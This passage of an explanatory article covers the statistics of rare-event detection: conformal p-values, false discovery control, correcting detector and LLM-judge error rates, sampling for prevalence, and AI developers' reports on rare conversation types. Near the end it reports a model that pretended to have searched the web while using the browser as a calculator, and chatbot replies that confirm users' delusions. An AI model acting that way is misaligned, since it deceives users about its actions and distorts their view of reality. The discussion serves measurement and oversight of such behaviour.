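If the new case is normal, it comes from the same source as the reference cases, so its rank among the 1,000 scores is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000. The chance of a p-value of 0.005 or less is therefore 0.5%. The p-values are valid for any detector, but those from a poor one seldom pick out anomalies.

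A p-value of 0.1% means that one normal case in 1,000 would score at least this high. It does not mean that the case has a 99.9% chance of being anomalous, because that chance also depends on how common anomalies are and how high they score.

### A worked example with 100,000 cases

Suppose a bank has 999 normal reference payments and screens 100,000 new ones, of which 100 are fraudulent. It flags every payment with a p-value of at most 0.001, meaning every payment that scores above all 999 reference payments. It should flag 0.1% of the 99,900 honest payments, which makes about 100 false alarms. If it also flags all 100 frauds, about half of its alarms are correct, but if it flags only 50 of them, about a third are.

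The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. For m cases and a target rate α, it sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most kα/m, and flags the k cases with the smallest p-values. The rule works because about mp normal cases have a p-value of p or less, so if k cases in total do, the share of false alarms among them is roughly mp/k.

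At a target of 10%, the bank can flag payments at the smallest possible p-value, 0.001, only if

k ≥ 0.001 × 100,000 / 0.1 = 1,000.

About 200 payments have the smallest p-value, 0.001, which is too few for the procedure to flag them. A cutoff of 0.002 would need 2,000 payments at or below it, and there are about 300. No cutoff works, so the bank gets no alarms. This result is correct for what the bank asked, because half of the payments at the smallest p-value are honest and 999 reference payments can't separate them any further.

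A larger reference set allows smaller p-values:

| Normal reference cases | Smallest p-value | Cases needed there | Cases there if 100 frauds beat every reference case | If 50 do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 200 | 150 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 100 | 110 | 60 |
| 99,999 | 0.00001 | 10 | 101 | 51 |

With 9,999 reference payments, the procedure flags about 110 payments if the detector separates all the frauds, and probably none if it separates only half. With 99,999, the procedure can also flag payments with slightly larger p-values. It then flags about 111 payments if the detector separates all the frauds and 55 if it separates half, and about a tenth of the flagged payments are honest in either case. Separating the frauds gets harder as the reference set grows, because the highest of 99,999 honest scores is higher than the highest of 999.

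In general, the flagged share of all cases must be at least 1/[(n+1)α], whatever the number of new cases, so screening smaller batches doesn't help. In a demonstration by Hennhöfer and colleagues on space shuttle data, 1,000 reference cases were enough. Their target α was 20%, so the procedure only had to flag 0.5% of the cases. It found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false.

Bates and colleagues also study a correction by Storey, which estimates the share of normal cases and raises the target accordingly. When 99.9% of cases are normal, the correction raises a 10% target to 10.01%.

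### One reference set

The figure of about 100 false alarms is an average over many possible reference sets, and the bank has only one. Its cutoff is the highest of 999 scores, which varies a lot from one set to the next. Bates and colleagues give the exact distribution of the false-alarm rate. Here, one reference set in ten leads to more than about 230 false alarms and one in ten to fewer than about 11. The bank would see the same excess or shortage in every later batch. With 99,999 reference payments and the same 0.001 cutoff, the expected number of false alarms would usually be within about 10% of 100.

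This matters for anyone who wants a probability. Normal cases have evenly spread p-values, so the formula for P(anomaly | s) becomes simple. For any group of cases with small p-values,

P(anomaly) ≈ 1 − (normal cases expected in the group)/(cases observed in the group).

The share γ hardly matters when anomalies are rare, because 1−γ is then close to 1. With 99,999 reference payments, the bank expects 100 honest payments at or below 0.001 and sees about 200 payments there. It can therefore estimate, without any labelled frauds, that the average probability of fraud in the group is about 50%, give or take seven points.

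With 999 reference payments, the same calculation can go badly wrong. If the reference set happens to result in only 11 honest payments being flagged, the bank sees 111 alarms, expects 100 to be honest and estimates a 10% probability of fraud, when 90% of the alarms are frauds. If 230 honest payments are flagged, the estimate is 70%, but 30% of the alarms are frauds.

Bates and colleagues adjust p-values so that they are valid for a given reference set with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The adjustment reduces the power to detect anomalies. With 1,000 reference cases, the smallest p-value rises from 0.001 to about 0.0046, so the bank in the example would need about 4,600 payments with the smallest p-value instead of 1,000.

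The nonconform package offers other options for small reference sets. Cross-validation uses every normal case for both training and reference, but its guarantee is weaker. The package can also smooth the reference scores into a continuous curve, which allows arbitrarily small p-values. Those values depend on the assumed shape of the tail beyond the most extreme reference score, and Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that they have no finite-sample guarantee.

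### Drift and contaminated reference data

All of this depends on exchangeability, which means the reference cases and the new normal cases could swap places without changing the probabilities. Payments from last spring may not be exchangeable with payments from December. Suppose that 0.5% of honest payments in December score above every one of 99,999 reference payments. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would flag them all, about 500, together with at most 100 frauds. More than 80% of the alarms would be false, against a target of 10%, and the p-values would not show it.

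If only the mix of normal cases has changed, reweighting can help. Each reference case is weighted by how much more common its kind has become. For example, if foreign payments have become twice as common, foreign reference payments count about twice as much. The weights usually have to come from a model, and no weight can make up for a kind of payment missing from the reference set. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee does not hold exactly with weighted p-values, so Hennhöfer and colleagues use a modified procedure.

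They also describe a running test for change, which starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it by 0.5/√p for each new p-value. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the value unchanged, larger ones shrink it, and three p-values of 0.01 multiply it by 125. If nothing has changed, the value has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. That bound requires p-values computed afresh as the stream goes on, and does not strictly hold when they all come from a single fixed reference set. The bank also can't tell from an alarm whether honest customers have changed their habits or fraud has become more common.

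Anomalies in the reference set make p-values too large, which is the opposite of what drift does. If five of the 999 reference payments are high-scoring frauds that nobody noticed, a new fraud has to score higher than all five to get a p-value of 0.001. In the extreme case, the bank skips the checking and uses 99,999 past payments that contain the same 0.1% of frauds as the new ones. The test looks for payments that differ from the reference data, but old and new frauds then have similar scores. The procedure would flag the new payments that outrank all but a few old frauds only if there were about ten times as many of them as there will be, so it flags almost nothing. Frauds in the training set are less serious, because they can weaken the detector but leave the p-values valid.

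The method therefore needs many labelled normal cases but no labelled anomalies. At a base rate of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 payments contains about ten frauds, which must be found and removed to leave only normal cases.

### Confidence on errors in supervised log detectors

Labelled anomalies let us test a detector's calibration, but the detector can still make confident mistakes. *Too Sure to Be Safe* (Li, Wang and Lu, 2026) studied supervised detectors that label sequences of supercomputer log messages as normal or anomalous, using datasets with between 0.5% and 32% anomalies. It measured "confidence on error", the average probability a detector gave its predicted class when it was wrong. On one dataset, this was often above 0.9 for missed anomalies and much lower for false alarms.

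A detector can be well calibrated and still be highly confident when it misses anomalies. With a cutoff of 0.5, a missed anomaly has an event probability below 0.5, so the confidence in "normal" is above 0.5, and for a rare event it is usually far above. If 1% of cases are anomalies, a detector that gives every case a probability of 1% is calibrated, but it misses every anomaly with a confidence of 0.99. Confidence on error, like other measures that group cases by the true outcome, depends on both calibration and how hard the event is to predict.

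It does measure whether mistakes get lower confidence than correct predictions, which is useful to an operator. If missed anomalies and correct all-clears both have a confidence of 0.99, reviewing the least confident predictions won't find the misses.

Li and colleagues compared several remedies for class imbalance on the anomalous cases alone. Class weighting lowered the average confidence on errors the most, from 0.996 to 0.718, and also reduced the calibration error and Brier score on those cases. Raising the odds of an anomaly by the same factor for every case would have a similar effect. If each average is treated as a single prediction, the probability of an anomaly rose from 0.4% to 28%, which multiplies the odds by about 98. Balanced weights at a 1% base rate would multiply them by 99. The comparison is rough because the weighted detector makes different errors, but the improvement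 could come entirely from overstating the risk of every case.

Their own remedy, LoRD (Log Reconstruction and Distance), tries to tell reliable predictions from unreliable ones:

1. Run the trained detector on held-out labelled cases and record its internal representation of each.
2. Take the cases it correctly called normal and train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, on their representations. Train another on the cases it correctly called anomalous.
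3. For a new case, use the autoencoder that matches the predicted label and measure the reconstruction error.
4. If the error is small, raise the confidence to 1 or towards it. If it is large, lower the confidence to about 0.5 or towards it. In between, leave it alone. The predicted label never changes.

LoRD reduced the confidence on errors to between 0.50 and 0.70 in all 20 combinations of dataset and detector. For one detector based on a language model, LoRD lowered it from 0.990 to 0.509, while temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.975. This difference is expected because temperature scaling uses only the score, while LoRD also uses the detector's internal representation.

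LoRD does separate missed anomalies from correct all-clears. With one detector on the Spirit dataset, missed anomalies had an average confidence of 0.51, while correct all-clears had 0.94. False alarms still had 0.90, so low confidence was little help in finding those. An operator who reviewed every doubtful all-clear would also have to read some correct ones. If the correct all-clears were all at either 0.5 or 1, an average of 0.94 would put about 12% of them at 0.5.

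LoRD's new confidence values are not probabilities. Its autoencoders are themselves an unsupervised anomaly detector, and LoRD uses a rule to convert their reconstruction errors into confidence. Suppose 50 of 10,000 sequences are anomalous and LoRD lowers its confidence in 500 all-clears to 0.5. At most 10% of those 500 can be anomalies, but half would have to be for the confidence to be calibrated. A confidence of exactly 1 also makes log loss infinite if even one all-clear with that confidence is wrong.

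Since held-out labels are available, a developer could fit a logistic regression relating LoRD's distances to the observed frequencies. The fit would need enough missed anomalies, which LoRD also uses to set its thresholds. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may be unstable when errors are scarce. At a base rate of 0.1%, 10,000 held-out sequences contain about ten anomalies, and a detector that catches eight leaves two misses to learn from.

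## How can an imperfect detector show how often a rare event happens?

A company that runs a chatbot may want to know how many conversations involve suicidal intent. It can't read millions of conversations, so it scores them with a detector. If the scores are calibrated, meaning that a fraction p of the conversations given probability p involve suicidal intent, their average estimates the base rate.

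The share of cases a detector flags does not estimate the base rate. The perfect model used earlier gives 2% of cases a probability of 0.30 and the rest a probability of 0.002, and the average of these probabilities across all cases is the true rate, 0.796%. With a cutoff of 0.5 the model flags nothing, and with a cutoff of 0.1 it flags 2% of cases.

The average is sensitive to small errors among the low scores. This model scores 98% of cases at 0.002, and those cases include a quarter of the positives. If it scored them at 0.004 instead, the average would be 25% too high. Errors among the high scores matter too. They helped make the wildfire forests' predicted totals differ by more than 40% between training settings.

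### Correcting the share of alarms

Many detectors answer only yes or no. Let q be the share of cases flagged and π the base rate, with a and b the false-positive and detection rates as before. The formula for noisy labels then holds for the whole population, with the detector as the labeller:

q = a + (b − a)π, which gives π = (q − a)/(b − a).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade text.

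Suppose a chatbot company's monitor flags 0.5% of conversations and catches 80% of the harmful ones. The estimated share of harmful conversations depends heavily on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate a | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63% |
| 0.30% | 0.25% |
| 0.40% | 0.13% |
| 0.45% | 0.06% |
| 0.50% | 0 |

Raising the false-positive rate a from 0.40% to 0.45% halves the estimate. As with single labels, an error in the detection rate b matters much less. With a at 0.40%, assuming that the monitor catches 70% of events instead of 80% changes the estimate only from 0.13% to 0.14%.

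The company has to estimate the false-alarm rate a from conversations it knows are harmless. If a is 0.40%, a set of 1,000 such conversations contains four false alarms on average. About 37% of such sets contain five or more, and the correction then returns zero or a negative number.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for this. With n screened cases, m₀ known negatives and m₁ known positives, the variance of the corrected estimate is about

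[ q(1−q)/n + (1−π)² a(1−a)/m₀ + π² b(1−b)/m₁ ] / (b−a)².

For the monitor, the middle term dominates. Measuring the base rate to within about a fifth of its true value takes roughly 100,000 known negatives. Labelling a random sample by hand would give the same precision with about 20,000 conversations, 25 of them harmful.

Lee and colleagues show that, for a rare event, the correction gives a more precise estimate than direct labelling with the same number of labels only if the base rate is above roughly a/[b(2b−1)], where a is the false-positive rate and b is the detection rate. When b is 80%, that threshold is about twice the false-positive rate. The monitor's base rate is a third of its false-positive rate, so direct labelling is the better use of labels.

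They also advise on how to divide the labels between known negatives and known positives. Their shortcut uses the share of items flagged in place of the true rate, which is reasonable when the detector is nearly perfect. Here it gives 28 negatives per positive, while minimizing the variance formula directly gives about 125.

### Spending a labelling budget

The monitor is more useful for choosing which conversations people should label. Suppose it flags 5,000 of a million conversations, 1,000 of which are harmful, and misses another 250 harmful ones. The true rate is 0.125%. The company can afford 6,000 labels.

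It could label 1,000 of the flagged conversations and 5,000 of the others. Each flagged conversation in the sample then stands for five, and each unflagged one for 199. If the reviewers find 200 harmful conversations in the first group and one in the second, the estimate is

200 × 5 + 1 × 199 = 1,199,

or 0.12%. Weighting each case by the inverse of its chance of selection keeps the estimate right on average, however good or bad the monitor is.

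A company with numerical scores can add a middle group of conversations with the next-highest scores. The last row below assumes that this group has 20,000 conversations, including 200 of the 250 missed ones.

| How the 6,000 labels are spread | Harmful conversations found, on average | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.5 | 37% |
| 1,000 flagged, 5,000 unflagged | 201 | 18% |
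| 1,100 flagged, 1,100 next-highest, 3,800 others | 231 | 11% |

Finding 201 positives would give an error of about 7% if they all counted equally. The error is 18% because it comes mostly from the one or two positives found among the unflagged conversations.

Labeling only the flagged conversations would give an estimate of 0.10%, and nothing in the data would show that it was too low. If users adopted new phrasing and the monitor began to catch 500 harmful conversations instead of 1,000, this estimate would halve while the true rate stayed the same. The unflagged group therefore needs to be sampled too, even though labeling 5,000 of its conversations finds almost no harmful ones. Even if none of those 5,000 were harmful, the monitor could still have missed about 600 harmful conversations.

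Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates the share of views that went to content breaking a given policy. An item's chance of selection is proportional to

(number of views) × (risk score + ε),

where the small constant ε keeps every item eligible, including items with almost no predicted risk. At a fixed number of labels, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample 6-fold to 11-fold across three policy areas.

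Relying too heavily on the score when sampling makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 0.5% violations and 10,000 labels, sampling by views times score narrowed the confidence interval by 46% compared with sampling by views alone. Squaring the score narrowed it by about another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a violation with a low score was then very unlikely to enter the sample and received a very large weight when it did.

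When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated score worse at separating violations from other content, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the interval widened by up to 63%. A detector that gets worse therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided that the labels are right.

### When a language model does the labelling

Pinterest labels items with a language model, which cut the cost more than tenfold. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of items are violations and a labeler wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the measured violations are false.

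In the example with 5,000 unflagged conversations, a labeller with that error rate would wrongly mark about five as harmful. Each counts as 199 conversations in the estimate, so together they add about 1,000 harmful conversations to a total that should be 1,250. Reviewers could remove nearly all of this error by rechecking only the six or so conversations marked harmful in this group.

Pinterest publishes uncorrected rates while the labeller's false-positive rate is small, and Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the Rogan–Gladen correction once that rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. They estimate the labeller's error rates on a human-checked subsample drawn with the same selection probabilities, because a labeller may make more mistakes on risky or widely viewed content. After an unusual rise, experts recheck the violations that influence the estimate most.

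Researchers who use language models to grade other models face the same problem, and they have proposed two main corrections. One is Rogan–Gladen. The other, prediction-powered inference, labels a random sample by hand and uses the judge to reduce the noise. In a refined form called PPI++, the estimate is

(share of positives in the labelled sample) + λ × (share flagged among all cases − share flagged in the labelled sample),

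with λ chosen to make the variance small. If λ is zero, the judge plays no part. For the chatbot monitor the best λ is 0.2, and it lowers the variance by only 16% compared with the human labels alone. Sampling by score lowered it about fourfold with the same monitor.

Lee and colleagues favour Rogan–Gladen because it remains valid when the hand-labelled data have a different base rate from the current data. Suppose the labelled conversations come from an old collection in which 1% were harmful, and the current rate is 0.1%. With λ = 1, the second method would estimate 0.28%, while Rogan–Gladen would give 0.1% if the judge's error rates have not changed.

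*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades. Many developers would like to measure these rates once and reuse them to compare several models. In a test on biology questions, b − a was 0.09 for answers from one model and 0.38 for answers from another. Fiedler reports a case in which sharing error rates between models led to a high-confidence but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. In simulations, PPI++ with separate labels for each model performed much better.

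These findings are compatible because one method requires stable error rates and the other requires a stable base rate. Hand-labelling a fresh random sample from the population of interest satisfies both conditions. At a very low base rate, the judge then adds little beyond those labels unless it is also used to choose which cases to sample.

Fiedler recommends reporting b − a, and how much it differs between models, before trusting a corrected estimate. This check is too weak for rare events. In the monitor example, raising a from 0.40% to 0.45% lowers b − a only from 0.796 to 0.7955 but halves the estimated base rate. The same difference in a can distort a comparison. Suppose two chatbots both misbehave in 0.1% of conversations, but the judge's false-positive rate is 0.40% on one and 0.45% on the other. Correcting both with 0.40% would give estimates of 0.10% and 0.16%.

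More capable judges should help. In Lee and colleagues' tests on votes between pairs of chatbot answers, none of seven judges beat direct human labelling at the same budget, though the stronger ones came closer. On an easier benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini beat human labelling. Neither test involved a rare event, which would require a far lower false-positive rate.

### When the base rate drifts

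Averaging a detector's calibrated probabilities overestimates how often an event happens if the event has become rarer since calibration. Suppose the chatbot monitor had the same error rates but was calibrated when 1% of conversations were harmful. A flagged conversation then had a 67% probability of being harmful, and an unflagged one had a 0.20% probability. If the monitor now flags 0.5% of conversations, these probabilities average 0.54%, more than four times the Rogan–Gladen estimate of 0.126%.

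Saerens and colleagues published a procedure in 2002 that corrects the average without new labels:

1. Start with the old base rate, π₀, as the current estimate π.
2. Multiply every case's odds by [π/(1−π)] / [π₀/(1−π₀)], always starting from the original odds.
3. Average the resulting probabilities and use the average as the new π.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until π stops changing.

In the example, the estimates start at 1%, fall to 0.54%, 0.37%, 0.29%, 0.24% and 0.21%, and eventually settle at 0.126%. A developer who stopped after five rounds would report a rate two thirds too high. Each round raises the likelihood of the new scores. If the detector outputs only alarm or no alarm, the procedure ends at the Rogan–Gladen estimate. With detailed scores, it can use more information than the share of alarms, so its estimate is more precise.

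The method requires calibrated scores, so scores from a model trained on resampled data or with focal loss need correcting first. It also requires pure prior shift, meaning that only the base rate changes and the score distribution within each class stays the same. If novelists start using the chatbot, for example, and the monitor's false-positive rate on harmless conversations rises from 0.4% to 0.6%, the estimated base rate triples to 0.38% even though harmful conversations have not become more common.

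Detailed scores allow a partial check of whether only the share of positives has changed (pure prior shift). If so, the new histogram of scores must be a mixture of the old histograms for positives and negatives. A poor fit shows that something else has changed, but a good fit is only weak evidence that nothing else has when there are a few hundred positives among a million cases.

*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) adapts the idea to a continuous stream of data. The method keeps the likelihood ratio from training, estimates the current base rate from cases the model classifies with confidence, and moves the decision threshold to match. Alsulaimawi proves that its decisions approach those of a system given the true base rate, if the rate changes smoothly and few cases lie close to the threshold.

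Counting confident cases is risky for an event that is hard to predict. If no conversation gets a probability above 30%, there are no confident positives, and the estimated rate falls towards zero. The procedure of Saerens and colleagues avoids this by averaging probabilities. The reported gains are also in F1, which measures yes-or-no decisions, so they don't show how accurate the estimated base rates are.

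Using Pinterest's daily samples requires no assumption about what has changed. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Dobi and colleagues can detect changes of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. They calculate this range as if errors were independent from day to day, and a change in the labeller would invalidate it.

### What AI developers have reported

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimates of rare kinds of conversation:

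| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Unhealthy emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide also includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs. Platformer multiplied the user figures by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups.

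The report warns that its estimates "may change materially", and a footnote explains that catching enough real cases means accepting some false positives. But the report gives no confidence intervals and no error rates for the detector, so a reader can't apply the Rogan–Gladen correction or tell whether OpenAI already has.

The user figures are especially sensitive to false positives if they count everyone with at least one flagged message. If each person sends 100 messages a week and the detector wrongly flags one message in 100,000, about 0.1% of harmless users would get a flag each week, which is more than the entire figure for psychosis and mania.

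In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. A small language model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which Anthropic reported as "roughly 1 in 1,300".

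Sharma and colleagues give 95% intervals that cover only the chance variation from sampling. For their estimate that 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations involve severe reality distortion, the interval runs from about 0.072% to 0.081%. In their validation, the screening step kept almost 90% of conversations with moderate or severe signs of any kind they studied. If it also misses a tenth of the severe reality-distortion cases, the corrected rate is 0.084%, which is outside the interval.

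False positives make the estimate too high. The larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating over 95% of the time, but that doesn't show how often it rated a moderate case severe. If it wrongly rated one conversation in 3,000 as severe, nearly half of the 0.076% rated severe would be false positives.

Sharma and colleagues also report that moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That trend comes from conversations on which users chose to submit feedback. Nobody knows each conversation's chance of entering such a sample, so reweighting cannot correct the trend. They mention a changing mix of users as a possible cause.

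OpenAI has since tested whether it can predict such rates before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A language-model grader measured the rate of each kind of misbehaviour in these replies, and the same grader measured it again after release.

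Across three releases, most of the simulation's forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates measured later. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 35.2. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall. The simulation was more accurate mainly for the rates that changed most.

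Using the same grader for both rates makes them comparable but doesn't test the grader. If the true rates were 1 and 10 per 100,000 and the grader added 20 false positives to each, the measured rates would be 21 and 30, and a forecast that was off by a factor of ten would look fairly accurate. A very low measured rate limits this problem, because the false-positive rate can't be much higher than the share flagged. The rate of 1.7 in the simulation suggests that false positives account for little of the 35.2, unless real conversations cause far more of them.

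Williams and colleagues also found that rates typically varied more within one model's deployment than between consecutive models, though changes to the system's instructions complicate that comparison. So a single measured rate may be out of date within weeks. Their figures exclude business customers, temporary chats and users who opted out of data use.

Outside researchers can't sample private conversations. OpenAI's alignment blog describes a test that used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and compared the results with rates from at least about 200,000 private conversations per model. In Williams and colleagues' paper, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. In a sample of about 100,000, a misbehaviour that occurs once in 100,000 replies would appear once on average, and more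 than a third of samples would contain none.

For still rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and reweighting the results, as Pinterest does. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million. But weighted sampling helps only if some score ranks conversations with the failure high, and nobody can train or check such a score for a failure that hasn't been seen yet.
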